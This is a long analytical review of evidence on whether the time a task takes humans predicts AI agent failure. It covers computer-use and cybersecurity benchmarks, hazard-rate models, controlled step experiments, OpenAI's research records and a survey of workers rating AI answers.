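The short tasks that agents fail often involve things people do without thinking. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks, but by then the button has moved. Video editing poses a similar problem, because an agent that sees a video as a series of still frames can't easily check the timing of a transition. Neither problem adds much to the time a person needs.

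Agents can also avoid such difficulties in ways people normally wouldn't. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script into the page to read the screen and press the keys. A task that is nearly impossible for an agent that relies on screenshots can therefore be easy for one that writes code.

XLANG Lab concludes that the pattern METR found in software carries over only partly to computer use. The percentages make the evidence about short tasks look stronger than it is. Only one split of the 108 tasks seems to fit all the published shares, with nine tasks under 30 minutes, 61 in the middle group and 38 over two hours. The 44.4% rate for the shortest group would then be four tasks out of nine, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 79%, which includes the rate for the longest group.

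Whether a task counts as "hard" also depends on which models are included in the average. If three strong models scored 40% on a task and two weak ones scored 10%, the average would be 28%, and the task would count as hard. XLANG Lab describes its cut-offs as illustrative. Its examples are good evidence that agents fail some short tasks, but the benchmark can't show how common such tasks are.

### Cybersecurity

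The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main cybersecurity suite and uses expert estimates for the rest. The tasks require finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and the longest takes people 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

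Newer models no longer fail the long tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. A success rate near 100% at every length can't be used to measure how length relates to difficulty, because the suite may be too easy. Six tasks are also too few to rule out a high failure rate on other long tasks. A system that could solve only 60% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six.

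The token limit may have strengthened the link between task length and difficulty in earlier results. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that AISI found models need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer. A fixed limit is therefore more likely to cut off work on long tasks than on short ones. AISI also found that higher limits lengthened its horizon estimates, and that without any limit the latest models succeed so often that it can't calculate their horizons.

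*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) covered a much wider range of lengths, from half a second to 25 hours, by combining five collections totaling 552 tasks. McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares predictions based on length with predictions that give every task the same chance of success, was between 0.25 and 0.40 for each model. Peters considers this a good fit. But the shortest tasks are single computer commands and the longest are hacking challenges, so the kind of task changes with length, as it does in METR's suite. Peters also gave the two oldest models a score of zero on all the hacking challenges without running them, so part of the link between length and failure for those models comes from the assumed scores.

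The best models in Peters' study had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software. Part of the difference probably comes from whose times were used to measure task length. For the hardest collection, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each challenge in an international competition, and challenges from that collection were his reference points for estimating other times.

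About five weeks earlier, Petrov and Volkov (2025) had estimated the horizon at about one hour in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They used a competition with more than 8,000 registered human teams and measured how long a median participant took from opening a challenge to solving it. They repeated the calculation, counting different shares of the top teams as experts, and the horizon stayed at a similar order of magnitude. Differences in challenges and agents may therefore also contribute to the gap between the two studies.

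Some failures in that competition had little to do with length. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to work with external machines, and the agents built by Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, weren't designed for that. One of them had solved 19 of 20 challenges at an earlier event where everything ran locally. In this competition it solved only five of 62, while another team's agent solved 20.

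A later study by Lyptus Research used ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that would take experts about three hours.

### Why the link is weak in some domains

The table compares the benchmarks that offer some evidence about the link between task length and difficulty. It includes METR's software suite, where the time tasks took humans accounted for about 80% of the variation in average AI success.

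| Domain | Source of human time | Range of lengths | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | Timed attempts, with some estimates | 1 second to 30 hours | Strong; slope about 0.6 |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | One person's rule of thumb for each difficulty level | About 4 to 80 minutes | Very strong; slope roughly 1.4 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | Assumed from the order of the questions | About 5 minutes to 4 hours | Present, but partly built into the times |
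| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Two experts' annotations | Narrow | Seems strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video questions (Video-MME) | Length of the video | Under 2 minutes to 1 hour | Very weak; slope about 0.14 |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | Two annotators' time ranges | Under 30 minutes to 6 hours | Weak up to 90 minutes, stronger beyond |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | Up to 12 hours | Not measurable for the newest models |
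| Cybersecurity (Peters) | Mostly estimates made with AI help | Half a second to 25 hours | Moderate to strong, but task types change with length |

A narrow range of task lengths weakens the correlation between length and difficulty, as it does for METR's tasks of 15 minutes to four hours. It also makes the slope less certain, but it doesn't by itself push the slope towards zero. Range alone can't explain why the relationship is weak in some benchmarks, since LiveCodeBench has the steepest slope in the table despite a fairly narrow range, and Video-MME has the flattest despite covering more than five doublings of length.

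However, a narrow range of task lengths can hide a real link with difficulty when time estimates are poor. Suppose that a benchmark's true lengths are spread evenly over four doublings, such as 30 minutes to eight hours, and that its true slope is 0.6. According to Alexander Barry, 80% of expert estimates for METR's suite fall within a factor of four of the true length. By a rough calculation, random errors of that size would flatten the measured slope to about 0.2, and METR's rule would exclude the benchmark. Over the 17 doublings of METR's own suite, the same errors would lower the slope only to about 0.55.

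OSWorld 2.0 has a similarly narrow range and imprecise times, so part of its flat stretch below 90 minutes could come from errors in those times. Averaging two annotators' times reduces the errors but doesn't remove them.

Errors that follow a task's apparent difficulty have the opposite effect and can create a link where none exists. LiveCodeBench's times come straight from difficulty labels. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study on predicting human times from AI results, includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how long hacking challenges take. The prompt describes a challenge's difficulty label as a hint and reserves estimates of five to ten hours for expert challenges with complex attack chains. Peters also used a language model to help with his estimates. If a model assigns long times to tasks that look hard to it, those times will predict AI failure partly because an AI system chose them.

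Real differences between tasks still explain some of the cases where length predicts difficulty poorly. The advertisement would still move before the agent clicks even if task times were measured more precisely, and on CG-Bench even the length of the relevant footage had almost no effect. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses workers' evaluations of AI output on job tasks, also found no particularly steep relation between task duration and AI success.

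Length seems to predict difficulty best when longer tasks require more dependent steps, as in the expense claim, or harder ideas, as is probably true of contest problems. Even when the link is strong within each of two domains, tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty between them. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

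## Theory and controlled experiments: why longer tasks might be harder

AI systems may fail more often on longer tasks because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, or because longer tasks tend to include harder steps. Laboratory experiments show that adding identical easy steps can be enough to make a system fail. On METR's tasks, though, chance mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents often get the same result every time they repeat a task. No study has yet measured how much each cause contributes on realistic work.

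### A constant risk per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of the first explanation. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central idea is the hazard, which is the risk of failing at each moment for something that hasn't failed yet. Ord assumed that the hazard is constant, so that each minute of human time carries the same risk of an error that ruins the task. The chance of success then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

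chance of success = 2^(−human time / 50% horizon)

The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so it can't reliably do a two-day task by working one day at a time.

To find the horizon for any other success rate p, we set the formula equal to p and take logarithms:

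horizon for p / 50% horizon = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (−0.223 / −0.693), and the 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of it (−0.01005 / −0.693). A system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

The formula would follow if a task were a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, with independent failures and no way to recover from one. How finely we divide the chain doesn't matter, so completing one 60-minute task is as likely as completing six 10-minute tasks in a row.

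### Whether the risk is really constant

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, though they have one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He also noted that a hazard rate constant for each agent but lower for newer ones would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling times in METR's study, 212 and 213 days. But any curve that keeps its shape as the horizon grows would explain that equally well.

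The ratio between the two horizons is evidence against a constant hazard. With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every system, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of about four to be within the margin of error, which is reasonable for one system but less convincing when the ratios for other systems are also above 3.1.

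Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall:

chance of success = 2^(−(human time / 50% horizon)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as human time increases. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI system, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones. The ratios that Kwa and colleagues found correspond to a k of about 0.63 to 0.82. With a k of 0.6, the risk per minute after an hour is about a fifth of the risk after the first minute.

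The table compares the curves for a system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The logistic column uses the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example.

| Human time | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 65% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% |
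| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% | 9% |

Compared with the other two curves, the constant-hazard curve overestimates success on short tasks and greatly underestimates it on long ones. Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because k was significantly below 1 for every system, though he notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better.

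The data don't favour either the Weibull or the logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI systems and the logistic for seven others. METR found that the two curves predicted results on unseen task families about equally well. After METR corrected for errors in human time, the curves also gave similar 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull and 7 hours 38 minutes with the logistic.

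The two curves give different horizons at very high success rates. In the 60-minute example, the 99% horizon is 18 seconds on the logistic curve and 3 seconds on the Weibull. Ord reports a larger gap, a factor of 20, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't use METR's data to determine how long a task they can safely give an AI system.

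A constant-hazard model fits Project Euler's mathematical problems better. Holmes and Schmitt fitted Ord's simple exponential decay curve to them and found moderate support for it. They also warn that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one correct mathematical idea rather than avoiding mistakes throughout a long argument. Success rates can therefore fall exponentially with the time humans need, even when a steady risk of error isn't the cause.

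### Why people's success falls more slowly

People's results on METR's tasks fit a constant hazard even less well. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours. Under a constant hazard, it would halve every 1.5 hours, falling to 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12, but it was still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord's paper gives the predictions as 12.5% and 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the gap. Hamilton estimates a k of 0.37 for people, well below the AI systems' values.

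One possible reason is that people are better at recovering from mistakes. But recovery doesn't necessarily change the shape of the curve of success against task length. If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five of them, only 1% of steps ruin the task. This raises the number of steps it can complete half the time from about 13 to 69, but the hazard (the chance of failing at each step) is still constant.

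The hazard falls only if agents or people make fewer errors later in a task or get better at repairing them. Hamilton suggests that it falls for people, because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails afterwards.

Pooling many baseliners, as METR's human curve does, can also make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant for each person. If two people have constant hazards, one with a half-life of 30 minutes and the other with a half-life of four hours, their average success rate is 50% at 72 minutes. A constant hazard with a 72-minute half-life would predict 10% success at four hours, but their average is 25%, almost entirely because of the stronger person.

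As Ord points out, the same thing can happen with a single AI system if some tasks carry more risk per minute than others. METR's tasks of the same length do vary widely in how hard they are for AI. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Hamilton interprets the low values of k as a sign that AI systems get better as they work, but the data record only whether each run passed, not when it went wrong, so they can't show how the risk changes during a run.

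### More steps or harder steps

If every task had the same risk of failure per minute and errors were independent, an agent that repeats a task about as long as its 50% horizon should succeed on some runs and fail on others. But GPT-5 got the same result on every run for about two-thirds of such tasks. Many failures must therefore come from fixed features of a task, such as a step that requires rare knowledge or a difficult inference.

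An agent may fail longer tasks more often because they are more likely to include a step it cannot do, even if their steps are no harder on average. Suppose that one in 20 ten-minute steps is beyond an agent, and that it always completes the others. A one-hour task has six steps and a 26% chance of including an impossible one. An eight-hour task has 48 steps and a 91% chance. The agent's average success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in Ord's model, although it either always succeeds or always fails at any particular task. Ord's formula could describe average success across tasks without describing what happens when an agent repeats one of them.

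Alternatively, longer tasks may have harder steps. A four-hour project might need an expert's insight that a 15-minute bug fix doesn't. METR's results don't show whether agents fail for this reason or because ordinary mistakes accumulate, since two imaginary agents could have identical success curves for different reasons. The first has an 84% chance of completing each quarter-hour of any task, so it completes 84% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The second makes no careless mistakes, but every task contains one difficult decision, which it gets right 84% of the time in 15-minute tasks and 6% of the time in four-hour tasks.

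A pass or fail for the whole task can't distinguish the two agents, so we would have to divide a four-hour task into 16 parts and start the agents on each part with the previous work done correctly. The first agent would pass every part 84% of the time. The second would always pass 15 of the parts and pass the remaining one 6% of the time.

Hamilton makes a similar point about METR's data, where human time and difficulty are so closely linked that a 50% success rate at a given task length is also a 50% success rate at a given level of difficulty. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't separate the two, because the longer ones would usually be harder in other ways too. Even comparing tasks within a family, as *InteractiveWorld* did, doesn't ensure that each step is equally hard.

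### Experiments with steps of fixed difficulty

Researchers can separate length from step difficulty by building tasks from identical steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or know any facts beyond the dictionary.

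All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. This is strong evidence that length alone can make a task harder for some AI systems.

The risk of error also rose as the models worked. Sinha and colleagues measured whether each new total was correct given the previous one, so a single early mistake didn't count against every later turn. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, so the longer text was part of the cause. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and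 colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason step by step before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

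Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could do no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A person who took ten seconds to look up and add each number would need about six hours for 2,176 of them, whereas GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's original suite was only about 25 minutes. METR wouldn't count the additions as one long task, but the comparison suggests that GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks have more to do with what the steps require than with how many there are. Sinha and colleagues likewise say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real agents must choose among many possible actions.

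*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four artificial tasks. In one, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each point with a tool to find the next. The table shows how often four of the models reached the end.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
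| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

These rates fall faster than they would under a constant hazard. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate was 87% at eight steps, so a constant hazard would give 76% at 16, but the actual rate was 13%. Each rate probably comes from only 15 runs, since all the rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

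Mittal concludes that success generally follows a constant-hazard curve, in which the chance of failing is the same at every step, because that curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The only alternatives tested were a straight line and a sudden drop, so the comparison didn't include a hazard that rises gradually. In Mittal's data, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which suggests a rising hazard. Some of that fall may be due to early errors carried forward, because the models rarely recovered from their first mistake.

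Success also depended on the type of step. For the same number of steps, success fell most steeply when models applied a series of edits to a piece of text, less steeply when they tracked account balances, and least for the strongest models when they followed one variable through a list of assignments. Step counts therefore aren't a common measure of difficulty across different kinds of task.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text a model had to read. Shortening the history made success fall faster, with a slope of 0.69 per doubling of steps instead of 0.44. Giving all the steps in one prompt hardly changed the slope. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and context length does not. But the shortened history may have lacked information the models needed, so the result doesn't show that long text is harmless.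 Sinha and colleagues ran a cleaner test, with a correct history, and found that long text did hurt smaller models.

Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are unreliable. They assume a success rate of 61% per step, which would give about 2% on an eight-step task, but Mittal reports 42%.

These experiments can be consistent with Hamilton's finding that the hazard falls with task length. Sinha and colleagues tracked accuracy within runs of identical steps, whereas Hamilton compared pass rates across many different tasks. An agent's risk of error could rise during each run while the hazard estimated across all tasks still fell, because some long tasks are easy.

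### The fewest actions a task needs

Outside such simple experiments, counting steps is harder. The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of task length, because a struggling agent takes more of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Researchers who measured length this way might conclude that a task's length had caused the failures that made it look long.

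*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price and checking out. The number stays at eight however many attempts a real agent makes.

Unlike human time, the minimum number of actions doesn't increase when an action requires more thought. A task with eight actions could take a person five minutes or all day. Comparing tasks with the same minimum but different human times could therefore help show whether harder steps matter. But someone has to work out the shortest solution, using an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task or a formal description of it. What counts as one action also differs between domains.

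Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as extra permission checks on a computer, or by combining several separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted the longer tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held steady or fell slowly after the first few additions, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later on operating systems and databases.

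If each added part carried the same risk of failure, the pattern would be the opposite, with the largest drop at the start. For example, an agent that passed each part 80% of the time would fall from 80% to 64% with the second part but only from 41% to 33% with the fifth. Either the risk rose as the tasks grew, or the later parts were longer or harder. Wang and colleagues didn't measure success on each added part separately, so their results can't show which.

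### Comparing a long task with its own steps

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes a way to measure that. The researchers would divide a long task into stages that can each be checked, and run the same agent on every stage from a correct starting point. Multiplying the stage success rates gives the expected success rate on the whole task, which they would compare with how often the agent completes the task from start to finish.

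For example, if an agent succeeds at each of ten stages 95% of the time, accumulated errors alone would lower its success rate on the whole task to 0.95^10, or about 60%. If it completes the task only 45% of the time, the further drop of 15 percentage points needs another explanation. The agent may have lost track of the goal, for instance, or damaged something early on that made later stages harder.

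The comparison can also show whether longer tasks have harder stages. If each stage of another ten-stage task had a success rate of only 90%, the predicted success rate for the whole task would be 35%. This prediction is lower only because the stages are harder, since the number of stages is the same.

Peng and colleagues measure the unexplained part with the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of the ratio of expected to observed success. In the example it is ln(60/45), or about 0.29. The residual is zero when the stages fully predict the result and negative when the agent does better on the whole task than predicted, perhaps because it notices and repairs earlier mistakes.

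Measuring the residual takes many runs. With 100 runs of each stage and 100 of the whole task, their approximate formula for uncertainty gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.54 in this example, so more than a thousand runs would barely be enough to show that the residual is above zero. The true interval would probably be wider, because the formula treats all the runs as independent.

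To separate length from difficulty, Peng and colleagues propose varying two things independently. One is dependency depth, the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage relies on the one before. The other is how hard the stages are, judged by the agent's measured success on them. A hundred unrelated renaming jobs are a lot of work but have almost no depth. Changing how a program stores its data may involve fewer stages, but each one builds on the last. They suggest software tasks of four kinds:

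| | Easier stages | Harder stages |
|---|---|---|
| Few dependencies | Separate repairs with tests that locate the fault | Separate repairs with ambiguous faults or security constraints |
| Long chain of dependencies | A clearly specified migration with checks along the way | A migration across several modules with little feedback |

If shallow and deep tasks have the same number of stages and the same success rates per stage, any remaining difference in overall success should come from the dependencies between stages. If depth stays the same and the stages get harder, the difference comes from the harder stages. Human completion time can't replace measurements of depth and stage difficulty, because two tasks that take equally long can differ in both.

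Peng and colleagues proposed this design but did not run it. They found no earlier study that had carried out the full procedure, though some had done parts of it. They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier code was correct, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In 318 of 663 failures later in a series, the same system had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Problems in the system's earlier changes may therefore explain nearly half of these failures, although some of the 318 could be due to chance. In the rest, the system failed even when it started from correct code, which suggests that the bug itself was too hard for it.

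On the SWE-Milestone benchmark, agents score roughly 80% or more when they start each milestone from a correct version of the software, but at best 38% when they have to continue from their own work. This gap doesn't measure the horizon residual, because nobody multiplied the success rates of the separate milestones in each chain to see how much of the gap ordinary errors would explain.

Even a large residual wouldn't identify the cause. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming projects, agents shortened their history partway through 71 runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Shortening the history may have caused the failures, or struggling agents may have produced more text to shorten. Peng and colleagues would test such explanations by changing one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's history while leaving its code unchanged.

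The result also depends on how researchers divide the task. Starting an agent at the stage "change the data model" tells it what needs changing, which it might never have worked out. That makes the stages look easier than they are in the full task and can produce a residual even if the agent's earlier work caused no problems. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

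## Records and ratings of real work: task length outside benchmarks

AI systems also do worse on longer tasks in real work, but the size of the effect varies widely. In OpenAI's records of its own research, success falls as estimated human time increases, about as steeply as on METR's tasks, but in a survey of American workers it hardly falls at all. In both, the kind of work affects success more than doubling or even quadrupling the task length does.

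### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI tracks how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* gave these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks are whatever researchers chose to delegate, so nobody selected them to suit a test. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes the method. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It then grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would take, which it used as a stand-in for difficulty. Its chart of success rates omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions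 or 50 users. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports that OpenAI updated its method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes a lot of work that is hard to check, so OpenAI's records may share some of benchmarks' bias towards clear-cut tasks.

The September figures also counted tasks that agents completed with human help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. The figures in both reports come from OpenAI, which sells the agents.

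### Length compared with kind of work

Each of OpenAI's two groups covers one doubling of human time, so the gap between them gives a rough slope. The slope was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, similar to the slopes METR found for individual systems. Two neighbouring groups can't show whether the same slope holds for much shorter or longer tasks.

Success varied far more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two others from the same study that appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

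| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

At the October slope, the gap between the top and bottom rows equals more than five doublings of human time. Task length could explain the whole gap only if a typical monitoring task took about a fortieth as long as a typical coding task, such as six minutes instead of four hours. Human time is also hard to define for monitoring, because someone may watch a training run for hours while doing very little, and the estimate depends on whether the waiting counts.

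This comparison favours the kind of work over length, because it compares the two extremes of a list of kinds with two neighbouring lengths. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The gap between communication and infrastructure is about as large as the gap from a fivefold difference in length. Length should therefore matter more than these broad categories between a 15-minute task and a full day's work, if the October slope holds over that range. Among tasks that all take a few hours, the kind of work predicts success better than length does.

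Changes in the kind of work delegated also make the rise since March harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. In September, it reported notable growth between January and August in agents' output on technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. If agents always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total with coding making up the rest, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The real shift may have been much smaller, but it could account for part of the rise.

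Delegation could also weaken the measured link between length and success. If researchers hand over a long task only when it looks routine, the long tasks in the records will be easier than long tasks in general.

### Workers' ratings of AI answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers a much wider range of jobs. The title refers to two ways AI could spread through them. If success falls steeply with task length, a better model suddenly makes tasks of a certain length feasible, like a crashing wave. If success falls gently, a better model succeeds slightly more often on tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

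Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They kept the 63% of tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do the task. The researchers gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and told them to answer in at most 700 words.

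Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that an example was realistic, then read answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The same workers estimated how long the task would take a person, nearly always after reading the answers. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 tasks, with a median human time of 2.75 hours.

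Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or higher. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of reaching that score by 0.27, or 0.08 per doubling, well below METR's cut-off of 0.25. The table compares the survey's fitted curve with GPT-5's curve on METR's original suite.

| Human time | Survey, all 41 models | GPT-5 on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 66% |
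| 4 hours | 59% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 26% |

Human time barely predicts whether a particular answer will be good enough, so it has very little predictiveness in Nguyen and Fithian's terms. Its pseudo-R², which is zero when a variable doesn't improve predictions at all, was 0.005. Yet when Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into 10 groups by length, human time accounted for 91% of the variation between the groups' average success rates. With 82 smaller groups, it accounted for 37%. As with the Project Euler problems, grouping makes human time look like a much better predictor than it is.

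The kind of work again mattered more than task length. Success ranged from 50% in legal jobs to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. At the survey's slope, that gap would require a thousandfold difference in length, but the legal tasks were only about twice as long on average. The slope was clearly different from zero in only 11 of 22 job families. Even in computing and mathematical jobs, it was 0.29 per tenfold increase in length, nearly as weak as in the survey as a whole.

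### Why length predicts so little in the survey

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data in the same way and got a slope four times as steep, 1.08 per tenfold increase in human time. That is 0.33 per doubling, less than METR's usual 0.6, probably because the refit pools models of very different ability. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds and the survey has almost none, but dropping METR's shortest tasks lowered the slope only to 0.99. Pooling models doesn't explain the survey's flat curve either, since most individual models had similarly flat curves.

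Workers' estimates of human time are surely imprecise, and random errors in them would flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's slope to match theirs. Alexander Barry's figures for expert estimates in METR's suite imply a median error of about a factor of two, and errors of that size probably explain only a small part of the difference.

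Mertens and colleagues think the type of task matters more. METR's software tasks mostly have definite right answers, while the survey's tasks are open-ended and draw on many kinds of knowledge. They also suggest that success falls more steeply when longer tasks contain longer chains of dependent steps.

The survey's design probably removed many of those steps. A manager who needs four days to prepare a recommendation may spend most of that time finding information and talking to people. The written example supplies the information, so the model only has to write a few hundred words, while the human time includes work the model never had to do. Workers estimated that tasks in computing and mathematical jobs took an average of 20 hours, but a 700-word answer cannot contain 20 hours of ordinary programming. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out work with files and software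 and repeated exchanges with other people. They argue that the word limit would, if anything, have hurt the models more on long tasks, though 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words.

The workers also judged answers by reading them, without running code or seeing what happened when someone followed the advice. Mistakes in judging flatten the curve too. Suppose workers accepted 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. A true fall in success from 86% to 26%, like GPT-5's between 15 minutes and eight hours, would then appear as a fall from 74% to 50%. That is still steeper than the survey's fall from 67% to 57%, so mistakes in judging would have to be very common to hide a link as strong as METR's on their own.

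The survey is good evidence that the time a task takes a human only weakly predicts how well a model answers a self-contained written request, but it can't show how often an agent would complete the whole job.

### Do benchmarks overstate how long a task AI can do?

Naam argues that benchmark time horizons exceed those in real work by a large and growing factor. He reads OpenAI's records, and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, as showing that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's chart puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, at four hours. To estimate horizons for newer systems, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of about five points has accompanied a doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33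 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, which is 41 times the Google figure.

METR's measured four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Projecting the trend to newer systems more than doubles that gap.

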